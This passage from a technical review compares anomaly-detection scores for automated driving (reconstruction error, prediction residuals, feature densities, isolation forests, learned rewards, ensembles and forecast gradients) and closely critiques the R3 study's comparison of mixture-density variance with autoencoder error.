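| Busy merge, everyone well spaced | 30, 42, 55, 63, 78 | 34, 38, 59, 58, 82 | 17.8 |
| Empty road, one car cutting in | 8, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 16, 100, 99, 100, 101 | 13.2 |

With a threshold of 15, the alarm goes off for the safe merge but not for the cut-in. In the cut-in, the network got the one distance that matters wrong by a factor of two, but averaging that error with the small errors in four easy slots kept the score below the threshold. Scoring each scene by its largest squared error instead gives 25 for the merge and 64 for the cut-in, which correctly ranks the cut-in higher. However, the largest error also tends to increase with the number of cars on the road.

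Camera images make the problem worse. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car painted brightly for a special event. No such car appears in the training videos, so an autoencoder that copies pixels is likely to flag it, even though it drives normally. Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore reconstructed a map of distances and a map of motion instead of the picture. This raised the AUROC from 58.7 to 64.1 per cent on dashcam videos of accidents.

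A *variational* autoencoder adds some order to the codes. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the decoder receives a random draw from that Gaussian. Chakraborty, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection*, write the loss as

*L = ‖x − x̂‖ + β · KL(μ, σ)*

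where *β* is a weight that the engineer sets. The KL divergence measures how far the code's Gaussian is from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one number it is

*KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)*

This penalty is zero for a standard Gaussian, 2 if the mean moves to 2, and 1.81 if the mean stays at 0 but *σ* shrinks to 0.1. It discourages codes that lie far out or are too precise, and it packs normal scenes into one continuous region with similar scenes close together.

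There is little evidence that the penalty helps detection. Chakraborty and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 87.0 per cent with it and 87.2 per cent without it. Ji and colleagues found that any such constraint made the reconstructions from one of their networks much worse, possibly because normal traffic is so varied, so they left the penalty out of that network.

### Prediction residuals

An autoencoder receives the same positions it has to output, so a network that copies well will also copy a swerve. A forecasting model predicts a road user's position before the swerve happens. The prediction residual is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and it can be computed as soon as the predicted moment arrives.

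The simplest forecaster assumes that every car keeps its current velocity. A car that starts to brake gently, at 2 m/s², ends up 1 metre short of the forecast after one second, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² ends up 4 metres short. A car that follows another at a steady 100 km/h with an eight-metre gap matches the forecast exactly.

Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving*, created the dataset on which many of these scores were first compared. Recordings of real traffic contained too few dangerous manoeuvres, and staging them would have endangered the drivers' lives. So human players drove two cars on a simulated highway, producing 113 normal recordings and 33 abnormal ones, three for each of eleven kinds of bad driving. The detectors trained on 80 of the normal recordings. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for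 a few of the manoeuvres. The density score in the last column comes from Wiederer and colleagues' own method, which the next part explains.

| Manoeuvre | Constant velocity | Recurrent autoencoder | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thwarting (hard braking) | 98.1 | 88.3 | 81.6 |
| Aggressive overtaking | 91.8 | 59.1 | 93.2 |
| Leaving the road | 88.7 | 91.1 | 98.2 |
| Tailgating | 77.2 | 35.9 | 84.9 |
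| Wrong-way driving | 63.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| All eleven kinds | 83.1 | 56.2 | 86.3 |

The constant-velocity rule has no trained parameters at all, and it came within about three points of the best detector. That says something about the dataset: much of what its players did wrong was abrupt. With three recordings per manoeuvre, the individual rows are rough estimates. Still, hard braking at the top and wrong-way driving at the bottom of the constant-velocity column are what the arithmetic predicts, since a driver on the wrong side of the road can hold a perfectly steady speed. (The autoencoder's 35.9 for tailgating is a reversed score, which probably arose because a steady track is easy to copy.)

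Chakraborty and colleagues compared reconstruction and prediction on the same recordings. A recurrent network, which processes a track one time step at a time, reached 56.2 per cent when it reconstructed the track and 72.5 per cent on average when it predicted the next step. The gain was unreliable, though, because two of the ten training runs ended at about 45 per cent, below chance.

Information about the lanes helped much more. The training recordings included traffic in both directions, so a wrong-way driver's movement looks normal unless you know which lane the car is in. Chakraborty and colleagues divided the road into five-metre blocks and, for each car, gave the network the positions of the blocks ahead, to the left and to the right that the car could legally enter. When a car crossed the divider, the network started to predict movement in the direction of the new lane, and the residual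 rose sharply. The AUROC for wrong-way driving was 99.3 per cent, compared with 73.2 for the density method. More context is not automatically better, since adding a module for the influence of cars on one another, without the lanes, had lowered the overall result to 54.2.

Even the lane-aware detector is some way from practical use. When set to catch 95 per cent of the abnormal frames, it also flagged 58 per cent of the normal ones, while the density method flagged 50 per cent.

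Residuals also fall before the danger has passed. In the motorway cut-in, the residual peaks while the other car moves sideways. Once that car has settled into the lane eight metres ahead and matched the speed of the traffic, the forecasts are accurate again and the residual falls, although the gap is as dangerous as before.

### Density in a network's features

A detector can check whether a network's intermediate code for a scene resembles the codes of normal scenes, instead of checking the network's output. The engineer runs all the normal recordings through the encoder, fits a probability density to the resulting codes, and scores a new code *z* by its negative log-likelihood, −ln *p(z)*.

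A common choice for *p* is a Gaussian mixture:

*p(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)*

The formula resembles that of an MDN, but the mixture describes situations instead of the actions that suit one situation. Suppose the code is a single number, with values around 0 when following another car and around 6 when overtaking. Both manoeuvres are equally common, and the values for each have a standard deviation of 1. A scene at 0 then scores 1.6, while a scene at 3, which is typical of neither manoeuvre, scores 5.4. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data would peak at 3 and rate that scene as the most normal.

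Wiederer and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training code and averages the curves' heights at the new code. This method doesn't require choosing a number of components, but the computation grows with the training set. It took 6.9 milliseconds with 100,000 stored codes and 111.5 milliseconds with a million.

Their encoder is a graph network designed for scenes with a changing number of cars. Each car is a node, described by its displacement since the last time step, and every pair of cars is connected. The network mixes the features of connected cars, then combines each car's features over 1.5 seconds of driving, so each code reflects a car's own motion and that of its neighbours. A decoder, only needed during training, reconstructs the tracks from the codes. Each car gets a density score at each time step, and the most unusual car determines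 the scene's score.

When both scores came from the same trained network, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 74.8 per cent and the density of the network's codes had an AUROC of 86.3 per cent. In a small test with four cars on the road instead of two, the AUROC was 52.4 per cent for reconstruction error and 89.4 per cent for density. Reconstruction error had a higher AUROC, 81.5 per cent, in a version of the network trained on plain squared error, so part of the gap between the two scores comes from the training loss.

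The strength of the connection between two cars is the inverse of the difference between their displacements. Two cars moving in the same direction at 3.0 and 2.9 metres per step have a connection strength of 10, while two cars approaching each other, each at 3.0 metres per step, have a strength of 0.17. The network therefore has almost no connection between a wrong-way driver and the car they are about to hit. Its input also leaves out the cars' positions, which Wiederer and colleagues suggest adding to improve on their result of 73.2 per cent.

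Density scores can only reflect information the encoder kept. An encoder trained to compress or forecast ordinary traffic may discard a detail that distinguishes a safe gap from a deadly one, and a density model fitted afterwards cannot recover it. Rare but harmless driving can also raise the score. In one recording labelled normal, the score rose when a car weaved a little, because the training set contained few such movements.

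### Boundaries and isolation

One-class methods learn only a boundary around the normal data, which is enough for an alarm, whereas a density assigns a value to every possible scene. The one-class support vector machine uses a similarity function to map the data into another space, then finds the plane that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin. A scene's score is its distance from that plane. An engineer has to choose how many normal examples may fall outside the boundary and how tightly it follows the data. On Wiederer and colleagues' codes, this method reached 86.0 per cent, almost the same as the density, but they had tuned it on a labelled fifth of the test data, including abnormal recordings.

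An isolation forest separates examples with random cuts, without estimating a density or fitting a boundary. Each cut picks one quantity and one value at random, and the cutting continues until every example is alone. Unusual examples tend to be isolated after few cuts. If all gaps in the data are between 30 and 60 metres except one of 8 metres, the first cut has a 22/52, or 42 per cent, chance of falling between 8 and 30 metres and isolating the 8-metre gap immediately. A gap in the middle of the main group takes many cuts. The score is based on the average number of cuts over many random trees.

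An isolation forest is fast, but each cut splits the data on only one quantity. If the training data include eight-metre gaps in queues and speeds of 100 km/h on motorways, neither value is unusual alone. The forest has to cut on both gap and speed before it can isolate a car travelling at 100 km/h eight metres behind another.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning offers another way to define normal driving. Assuming that expert drivers have goals, researchers fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, so that the experts' driving earns a high total. Driving that earns a low total would then be suspect.

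Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned the reward from rankings. They took a competent driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator, added increasing amounts of noise to it, and assumed that more noise meant worse driving. A network *r(s)* then learned to put pairs of drives in the right order. If *J* is the sum of a drive's rewards, the predicted probability that drive *j* is better than drive *i* is

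*P = exp(Jⱼ) / (exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ))*

If the two drives have totals of 5 and 3, the network gives the first an 88 per cent chance of being better. Training raises this probability for pairs in which the first drive had less noise.

A detector could raise an alarm whenever the reward is low. One from 2019 does roughly this, using a threshold on how far a drive departs from the learned reward. When Bastola and colleagues reproduced it, it classified only 27 per cent of the drives correctly.

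Their own system, TRAP, passes the reward, the sensor readings and the actions to DistilBERT, a small language model retrained as a classifier on drives labelled by whether they ended in a crash or off the road. The training sequences stop at random points before the end, so the classifier has to learn early signs of these outcomes. Engineers do not have to label kinds of bad driving, but TRAP needs examples of crashes as well as normal driving, and crashes are easy to obtain only in a simulator.

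The test used rules to label zigzagging, tailgating, sudden braking, sudden turns and frequent lane changes in more than 14,000 simulated drives. TRAP caught 90 per cent of the abnormal drives (its recall), and 75 per cent of its alarms were correct (its precision). An isolation forest had a precision of 95 per cent but a recall of only about 54 per cent. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82 for TRAP, 0.69 for the isolation forest and 0.61 for a one-class support vector machine. Flagging every drive would also have scored 0.61, because about 44 per cent of the drives were abnormal.

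Two details weaken the result. A turn counted as "sudden" above a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s², a limit taken from research on passenger comfort, so many of the abnormal drives may have been unpleasant but not dangerous. And when Bastola and colleagues simulated a lidar that loses many of its readings, the isolation forest's score rose to 0.87, matching TRAP's. They suggest that noise can increase the contrast between normal and abnormal drives, but the improvement may also mean that the detector is responding to something other than the driving.

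### An ensemble of detectors

Each score misses something different, so Ji and colleagues combined several in a system called Xen. It uses video from a single forward-facing camera and contains three "experts", each trained on normal video.

The scene expert judges the whole image. One half predicts the next frame from the last four and measures how far the real frame differs. This reveals a spin or a sideways knock, but it misses the ego vehicle sliding slowly into the car in front, because each frame is predictable from those before it. The other half reconstructs the maps of distance and motion mentioned earlier. A car that close to the camera is unusual in these maps, however slowly it got there.

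The interaction expert covers pairs of other road users. It compresses the movements of their bounding boxes (the rectangles that a detection program draws around them) over three frames into four numbers, then reconstructs the movements from those numbers. Two cars that close in on each other without slowing down should give a large reconstruction error, even if each track looks smooth. To limit computation, the expert considers at most the twenty closest pairs. It averages their errors, so in heavy traffic the normal pairs dilute the error from a single abnormal pair, just as the empty slots dilute the error from the cut-in.

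The behaviour expert predicts each road user's bounding box for the next ten frames. Each frame therefore has ten earlier predictions, and the anomaly score is the spread among them. The spread is small for a car in steady motion but grows when a car skids, because predictions made before the skid differ from those made after it. Ji and colleagues scale the spread by the height of the box, because the same shift in pixels represents a much larger movement for a distant car, which appears smaller. Without the scaling, the expert's AUROC fell from 68.4 to 66.7 per cent.

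The three experts produce four scores in different units, two of them from the scene expert. Xen first subtracts each score's mean on normal driving and divides by its standard deviation. It then smooths the scores with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. At every frame, the filter moves its estimate of each score part of the way towards the new measurement, and the noise levels set by the engineer determine how far. Once the filter has settled, the published settings move the estimate about 27 per cent of the way per frame, so it covers about four fifths of a jump in five frames, or half a second. This mostly removes one-frame glitches but delays the response to lasting changes.

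The final score is the average of the four experts' estimates, and the alarm threshold is the average of their four thresholds. This makes it hard for one expert to trigger the alarm alone. If each threshold were 3, a score of 8 from the interaction expert and 0 from the others would average 2, too low to trigger the alarm.

Ji and colleagues tested Xen on 1,490 dashcam clips from the Detection of Traffic Anomaly dataset, each with one accident or loss of control. The scene expert alone reached an AUROC of 69.1 per cent. Adding the interaction expert gave 72.5, and adding the behaviour expert gave 74.4. The best earlier system, which also combined two detectors, reached 68.4. Xen did better on accidents that involved the ego vehicle (77.3) than on accidents between others (70.6), where the cars are often small in the image. Its lowest score was 60.2, for other vehicles hitting an obstacle.

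The study is valuable partly because it corrects how such results are computed. Earlier work rescaled the scores of each clip to run from 0 to 1 before pooling them. Every clip contains an accident, so guaranteeing a score of 1 somewhere in each clip builds in the knowledge that an accident occurs and leaves only its timing to be detected. A monitor in a moving car could not rescale scores this way, because it would need to know the highest score of the whole drive before the drive ended.

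The clips are also limited as a test of accident prevention, because their labels mark a frame as abnormal only from the moment the accident has become inevitable. A detector could therefore score perfectly and still be too late to avoid the collision, though it might reduce the impact or warn of a crash further up the road. In the motorway cut-in, the detector would also rely mostly on the scene expert, because the ego vehicle has no bounding box in its own camera and so can't be paired with the car ahead.

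### The gradient of a forecast

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) returns to prediction but uses a different anomaly score. Its method attaches to an already trained trajectory predictor without changing the predictor's forecasts.

They cut the observed track of a road user in half. For the Shifts dataset, that means the last five seconds, or 25 positions, split into 12 and 13. The predictor's own encoder, with its weights frozen, turns the first half into a code. A new decoder, trained on normal driving, predicts the second half from that code as a mixture of Gaussians. Since the second half has already happened, the loss is available at once, with no need to wait for the future:

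*L = −ln p(second half | first half)*

The obvious score would be the size of *L*. De Vita and colleagues instead compute how steeply *L* changes with the input *h* of the decoder's last layer, and use the length of that gradient:

*S = ‖∂L / ∂h‖*

This measures how strongly the network's internal state would have to change to fit what the car did. Two forecasts can have the same loss, but the gradient is larger for the one that was confident and wrong, as a single Gaussian shows. Leaving out a constant, the loss for a true position *y* is ln *σ* + (*y* − *μ*)²/2*σ*², and the size of its slope with respect to the predicted position *μ* is |*y* − *μ*|/*σ*². A vague forecast with *σ* = 2 metres that misses by 1 metre and a confident forecast with *σ* = 0.5 metres that misses by 0.87 metres both have a loss of 0.82. The slope is 0.25 for the vague forecast and 3.5 for the confident one.

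The Shifts test measures whether a detector can distinguish familiar driving conditions from new ones. The training data cover some of the dataset's cities, and the test data add Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv and more kinds of rain and snow.

| Method on Shifts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gradient score | 71.0% |
| Gaussian mixture on the predictor's codes | 56.8% |
| Imitative planning, single networks | 51.8% and 52.8% |
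| Imitative planning, ensembles of five | 50.9% and 52.1% |

The ensembles, which are related to Filos and colleagues' planner, did no better than single networks. The gradient score did clearly better than all of them, but it still ranked the unfamiliar scene as more anomalous than the familiar one in only 71 per cent of pairs.

The loss itself had an AUROC of just 51.0 per cent, so the detection ability seems to come entirely from the gradient. But the gradient's advantage depends on where it is taken and on the model. Taking it at the code instead of the last layer gave 60.2 per cent, and taking it over all the network's weights gave 58.7. For an ordinary autoencoder, the last-layer gradient was as useless as the loss (50.6 and 50.0). This makes sense because the slope of a squared-error loss at the output is just twice the error, and the model outputs no confidence that could affect it.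 The comparison changed both the task and the type of loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from forecasting and how much from a decoder that outputs its own uncertainty.

In the second experiment, De Vita and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a planner for each of three tasks in a highway simulator and recorded 10,000 collision-free drives as normal data. They then scored 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the score one second before the impact.

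| Method | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Isolation forest | 99.1% | 67.9% | 91.1% |
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 64.3% | 85.1% |

At the intersection, the score outperformed the autoencoder by more than thirty points. Merging does not distinguish the methods, because the drives that ended in a crash looked so different that all the methods detected them. The score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute, which is fast enough to use while driving.

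Half of the test drives ended in a crash, a far higher share than on real roads, so we can infer little from the result about how many alarms would be false in traffic. De Vita and colleagues also do not state when during the safe drives they took the scores. If most collisions happen in the middle of the junction and the safe scores come from anywhere along the route, part of the 96.1 per cent could reflect the car's location rather than how much danger it was in.

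The third experiment is less convincing. De Vita and colleagues took Argoverse, another collection of recorded traffic, removed one kind of driving from the training data, and checked whether the score detected it in the test data. The AUROC was 71.3 per cent for right turns, 70.3 for left turns and 79.2 for cars above the median top speed. For the same three tests, the best of the density, one-class and isolation methods reached 61.0, 55.2 and 70.8. However, the results varied noticeably between training runs, and the removed manoeuvres often had *smaller* gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to training that failed to converge after they removed so much data. They do not explain how the AUROC could exceed 70 per cent despite the reversal. The evaluation may have treated small gradients as the warning sign, but an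 engineer would know to do that only after seeing labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar driving.

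## Which dangers does each method catch?

To compare which dangers the methods catch, researchers need to compute both kinds of score on the same recordings of several dangers. Oh and colleagues did this in the R3 study. They staged bad driving with real cars, trained an MDN and a variational autoencoder on expert driving, and measured how well each score detected each kind of danger.

### Staging the dangers

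The recording car was a Hyundai Ioniq with three laser scanners, a windscreen sensor that located the lane, and a satellite and inertial navigation unit. Software grouped the laser returns into vehicles, fitted a box to each and tracked the boxes over time to estimate speeds, accelerations and turning rates. The detectors worked on the resulting lists of tracked vehicles, so their input included any tracking errors.

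The 42,400 expert frames amount to about 71 minutes of driving at ten frames per second. They come from thirteen drives, with 18,400 frames from a test track in Siheung, South Korea, 12,000 from nearby urban roads and 12,000 from highways. The abnormal part has 20,355 frames, or about 34 minutes, from 369 staged situations modelled on a European catalogue of common accidents. All of it comes from the test track, where a control tower supervised the work, as RLLAB's *Datasets and Benchmarks*, the Seoul laboratory's list of its datasets, also notes. The team fixed the vehicles' paths in advance and staged only the less risky situations, so the "near-collisions" in R3 were rehearsed and the worst kinds are missing.

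Oh and colleagues ran every test twice, once with one frame of input and once with five. With one frame, the MDN, which had ten components, predicted the current action from the 33 state numbers listed earlier. With five frames, it predicted the fifth action from five successive states and the first four actions, 173 numbers in all. The autoencoder received the same inputs as the MDN and reconstructed them.

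The table gives the AUROC for the two main scores, with the best result for each danger in bold. "Variance" is the between-component variance.

| Danger | Recordings | Frames | Variance, 1 frame | Variance, 5 frames | Reconstruction, 1 frame | Reconstruction, 5 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable driving, straight road | 45 | 6,360 | 0.769 | **0.843** | 0.363 | 0.548 |
| Failed lane keeping, straight road | 49 | 6,650 | **0.824** | 0.801 | 0.402 | 0.536 |
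| Dangerous lane change, straight road | 50 | 1,785 | 0.649 | 0.746 | **0.827** | 0.774 |
| Dangerous overtaking, straight road | 30 | 925 | 0.541 | 0.783 | **0.850** | 0.804 |
| Near-collision, straight road | 96 | 5,620 | 0.533 | 0.647 | **0.778** | 0.718 |
| Unstable driving, crossroad | 28 | 1,380 | 0.799 | **0.901** | 0.227 | 0.593 |
| Failed lane keeping, crossroad | 8 | 530 | 0.842 | **0.860** | 0.243 | 0.492 |
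| Near-collision, crossroad | 180 | 5,145 | 0.607 | 0.788 | **0.835** | 0.779 |

(The published table has two columns headed as straight-road lane keeping. The second must be the crossroad one, which otherwise has no column.)

The between-component variance is best at detecting unstable driving and failed lane keeping, while one-frame reconstruction error is best at detecting lane changes, overtaking and near-collisions. Oh and colleagues recommend using the variance with five frames and the reconstruction error with one.

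### Ego behaviour or surroundings?

Oh and colleagues explain that the methods catch different dangers because they respond to different drivers. They take high variance to mean that the ego vehicle's action varies a lot, so the ego driver is unsteady. When reconstruction error is high, they infer that the surroundings differ from the training data and that other drivers are causing the danger.

The second half of this is partly circular. They class lane changes, overtaking and near-collisions as problems with surrounding drivers *because* reconstruction error catches them, then say that reconstruction error is good at catching problems with surrounding drivers. Labelling each recording with the car that made the unsafe move would settle whether that is true.

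The first half confuses variation in the driver's steering with the MDN's variance, which is the spread of the network's predictions and can be wide even when the driver holds the wheel still. In the one-frame test, the network did not receive the driver's current action. The variance more likely depends on the car's position. Experts seldom straddle a lane line, so training does little to keep the mixture components' predictions close together there.

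A simpler explanation may lie in the inputs. Thirty of the 33 numbers describe neighbouring vehicles, so if the autoencoder's errors are spread evenly, about 91 per cent of its score concerns other cars, and a weaving ego vehicle has little effect on it. The MDN instead learns to predict the ego vehicle's action, so its output should depend heavily on lane deviation, and on neighbouring vehicles only where the experts reacted to them.

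The experiment therefore changed both the method and the thing being modelled. An MDN that forecast the neighbours' motion might catch cut-ins well, and an autoencoder that copied only lane deviation and steering might catch weaving well. Results from other studies are consistent with this. In the trajectory predictor of Marvi and colleagues, high uncertainty was associated with close interactions between road users. In the simulator tests of Grewal and colleagues, where the task was to stay on the track, an autoencoder that copied camera images caught most of the failures. Drifting changes the camera image but doesn't necessarily change most of the R3 inputs.

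So R3 is good evidence that these two detectors catch different dangers, but much weaker evidence that, in general, uncertainty estimation is suited to detecting dangers from the vehicle's own behaviour and anomaly detection to detecting dangers from its surroundings.

### One frame or five

Five frames at ten per second span 0.4 seconds, enough to show movement. A single frame can show that a car is half a metre left of the lane centre, but not whether it is holding its position, returning or moving further out. If its last five offsets were 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 metres, it is moving left at half a metre per second and will soon cross the line. The four past actions also show whether the driver has been steering back and forth. Oh and colleagues attribute the improvement in the between-component variance to this extra information.

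The biggest improvements, though, were on dangers attributed to other drivers. The AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.783 for overtaking and from 0.607 to 0.788 for crossroad near-collisions. The sequence may help because it shows a nearby vehicle closing in. It may also help because the past actions show the ego driver already braking or swerving. In that case, the score would rise only after the driver had noticed the danger, and a warning based on it would come late. Training the MDN on five states without the actions would distinguish between the two explanations.

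Oh and colleagues report that five frames make the reconstruction error perform worse, but this is true only of the four dangers on which it was already useful. On the other four, where its ranking had been reversed, the AUROC rose, and the average over all eight increased from 0.57 to 0.66. One possible reason for these opposite changes is that numbers about the ego vehicle make up a larger share of the longer input (23 of 173 instead of 3 of 33), and eight of those 23 record what the driver did.

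Such results can depend heavily on the number of frames, as they did for the MDN's other two scores. With one frame, the entropy of the mixture weights had an AUROC of at least 0.64 on every danger and beat the between-component variance on six of the eight. With five frames, its AUROC fell below 0.5 on five dangers. On unstable crossroad driving, it fell from 0.857 to 0.265, and the AUROC of the average component variance fell from 0.610 to 0.294.

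Taken together, the five-frame figures for unstable crossroad driving describe an odd sort of uncertainty. Compared with expert frames, the abnormal frames tended to have more of the weight on a few components, and narrower components, and yet a *higher* between-component variance. With two components whose weights are *p* and 1 − *p* and whose means are a distance *d* apart, that variance is

*p(1 − p)d²*

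With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the means have to be more than 0.92 rad/s apart for their variance to exceed the 0.04 of the earlier fork, where they were 0.4 rad/s apart. So in the R3 network, the means must have spread faster than the weights concentrated. If the weights had concentrated faster, as in the earlier softmax example, the study's best score would also have been reversed. Oh and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so we don't know how much the results vary between training runs.

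### When normal driving scores higher

One-frame reconstruction error has an AUROC of 0.227 on unstable crossroad driving, so in 77 per cent of pairs, a normal frame gets a larger error than a frame of unstable driving.

Traffic is the likely cause. Weaving can be staged with a single car, while the expert drives include highways and urban roads, which usually have traffic. Each additional neighbour gives the autoencoder six more numbers to reconstruct, as in the busy merge described earlier, so a weaving car on an otherwise empty track may be one of the easiest scenes to reconstruct. A near-collision needs another car close by, at a distance and angle that the expert recordings rarely contain. Oh and colleagues do not test this explanation. A simple test would compare frames with equal numbers of neighbours.

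Changing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC on unstable crossroad driving to 0.773 but lower it on crossroad near-collisions to 0.165. An engineer could instead set the alarm to go off for unusually small errors as well as unusually large ones, but if the traffic explanation is right, it would also go off on quiet roads.

Oh and colleagues dismiss the average component variance because its AUROC is below 0.65 everywhere and, they say, below 0.5 everywhere with five frames, although it reached 0.536 on straight-road near-collisions. But its five-frame AUROC of 0.205 on crossroad lane-keeping failures is as far from chance as 0.795, because it usually ranked those failures below normal driving.

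Camera images pose a similar problem. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* reports that the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably, and that likelihood alone was often misleading.

### Do the two scores work together?

Oh and colleagues did not score a combined detector in the R3 study, although they promise a combined method in the introduction. They conclude in the abstract that using both methods makes it possible to distinguish most of the abnormal cases, but they base this on whichever method's score turned out better for each danger.

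Choosing between the two recommended scores in this way gives an average AUROC of 0.84. Five-frame variance alone averages 0.80, with a worst result of 0.647. But choosing between the scores requires knowing in advance which danger to look for, and a car on the road does not have that information.

The obvious way to combine the scores is to put them on a common scale and add them. A rough calculation shows the problem. Assume that each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both normal and abnormal frames, and that the two scores are independent. An AUROC of *A* then corresponds to a shift of

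*d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A)*

between the two curves, where *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For unstable crossroad driving, five-frame variance has a shift of +1.82 and one-frame reconstruction error has a shift of −1.06. Added together, the scores have a shift of only 0.76, while the standard deviation grows to 1.41. The AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.65.

| Danger | Variance alone (measured) | Sum of both scores (estimated) |
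|---|---|---|
| Unstable driving, straight road | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Failed lane keeping, straight road | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Dangerous lane change, straight road | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Dangerous overtaking, straight road | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Near-collision, straight road | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Unstable driving, crossroad | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Failed lane keeping, crossroad | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Near-collision, crossroad | 0.79 | 0.90 |
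| Average | 0.80 | 0.76 |

These estimates rely on simplifying assumptions, and real scores are probably skewed and correlated. Still, adding a reversed score seems unlikely to help much with weaving. Giving the reconstruction error a smaller weight would reduce both the harm and the benefit. A classifier that treats low and high errors differently could do better, but it would have to learn the difference from labelled examples of bad driving.

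Averaging can work when every part contributes something. In Xen, the dashcam system, each added expert raised the overall AUROC.

An either-or rule avoids the cancellation by raising an alarm when either score passes its own threshold, so a low reconstruction error cannot offset a high variance. The rule can also produce more false alarms than either score alone. If each score wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal frames, the rule wrongly flags 5 per cent when both scores flag the same frames, 9.75 per cent when their false alarms are independent and 10 per cent when they never overlap.

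To bring the total back to 5 per cent, the engineer has to raise both thresholds until each score flags about 2.5 per cent. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the either-or rule then catches 44 per cent of unstable crossroad frames, down from 57 per cent with variance alone, and 25 per cent of straight-road near-collision frames, up from 13 per cent. Many engineers would accept that trade-off because a near-collision is more urgent than weaving, but the rule still misses three quarters of the near-collision frames.

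### Other differences between the recordings

All the abnormal frames come from the test track, while 57 per cent of the expert frames come from elsewhere. A detector that only recognised the track would give every frame there a score of 1 and every other frame 0. If the expert frames used for testing have the same mix of locations as the full set, each abnormal frame would score higher than 57 per cent of them and tie with the other 43 per cent. The detector's AUROC would be 0.78, even though it has no information about danger.

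That matches five-frame variance's result on overtaking. Reversing the detector's scores would give an AUROC of 0.22, close to the reconstruction error's 0.227 and 0.243 on the two crossroad dangers where its rankings were reversed. The similarity may be a coincidence. The networks received no map coordinates, but speed and the amount of traffic can distinguish a highway from a test track nearly as well as coordinates would.

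However, location cannot explain the whole pattern, because all eight kinds of danger were recorded at the same site and reconstruction error still ranks near-collisions high and weaving low. The differences between dangers are therefore more trustworthy than any single figure. Comparing the abnormal frames only with the 18,400 expert frames from the track would remove most of the doubt about location.

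The categories also overlap. The recordings in the table add up to 486, although there were only 369 situations. The straight-road frames add up to 21,340, while the study gives a subtotal of 13,300. The crossroad frames match their subtotal. Oh and colleagues say that the hazard types cannot be strictly separated, so some straight-road recordings presumably count towards several categories. An overtaking manoeuvre that nearly ends in a crash, for example, might count as more than one type. Shared recordings make the results for different dangers look more alike, which fits with the contrast in reconstruction error being sharpest at the crossroad, where the counts show no overlap.

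Some categories are very small. Failed lane keeping at the crossroad has 530 frames, but they come from only eight recordings, and frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If the ranking of one recording went from perfect to random, the AUROC would drop by about 0.06, which is more than the 0.018 difference between one and five frames on that danger.

Oh and colleagues don't say, in their paper or on their project page, how they divided the expert recordings into training and test sets, and RLLAB's dataset list doesn't include the split either. The published average precision (AP) allows a rough estimate of the number of normal (expert) test frames, because a score close to chance has an AP close to the proportion of abnormal frames. On crossroad lane-keeping failures, five-frame reconstruction error has an AUROC of 0.492 and an AP of 0.049. With 530 abnormal frames, that implies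 roughly 10,000 normal ones. Other near-chance results imply between 8,000 and 10,000. Oh and colleagues may have held back about a fifth of the expert data for testing, which would be 8,480 frames.

If they drew that fifth at random from all the frames, nearly every test frame would have a neighbour in the training set recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later. The networks would then score expert test frames as more familiar than frames from a new drive, and every AUROC above 0.5 would probably be too high. Holding back whole drives avoids this, but would leave only two or three of the thirteen for testing.

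AP scores for these dangers aren't directly comparable because the chance level of AP equals the prevalence of dangerous frames, which differs between them. Using the same estimate of 8,480 normal frames, prevalence is about 43 per cent for unstable driving on the straight road and 6 per cent for failed lane keeping at the crossroad. Five-frame variance has an AP of 0.818 on the first, which is 1.9 times chance, and 0.340 on the second, which is 5.8 times chance. It therefore does better relative to chance on failed lane keeping, despite the lower AP.

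AP can be compared fairly within one danger, and here it makes the division between the methods less clear. On crossroad near-collisions, reconstruction error has the better AUROC (0.835 against 0.788), but five-frame variance has the better AP (0.646 against 0.622). AP gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so a monitor that can raise only a few alarms might do better with the variance on this danger.

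### Two scores on one trajectory predictor

A cleaner comparison would keep the network fixed and change only the score. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, did this with software that forecasts where other road users will go. (Julian Wiederer also led the simulated-highway study described earlier.)

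The predictor's encoder turns each road user's last five seconds, and the lanes and traffic within 50 metres, into a code of 128 numbers. Wiederer and colleagues froze the encoder and attached two small modules. One is a density score, a mixture of six Gaussians fitted to the training codes. The other is a network trained to predict the size of the forecast error. Its training data needs no hand labelling, because every recording shows where the road user went next. The team uses the predicted error as its measure of uncertainty, so the measure comes from supervised learning rather than from the spread among several predictions.

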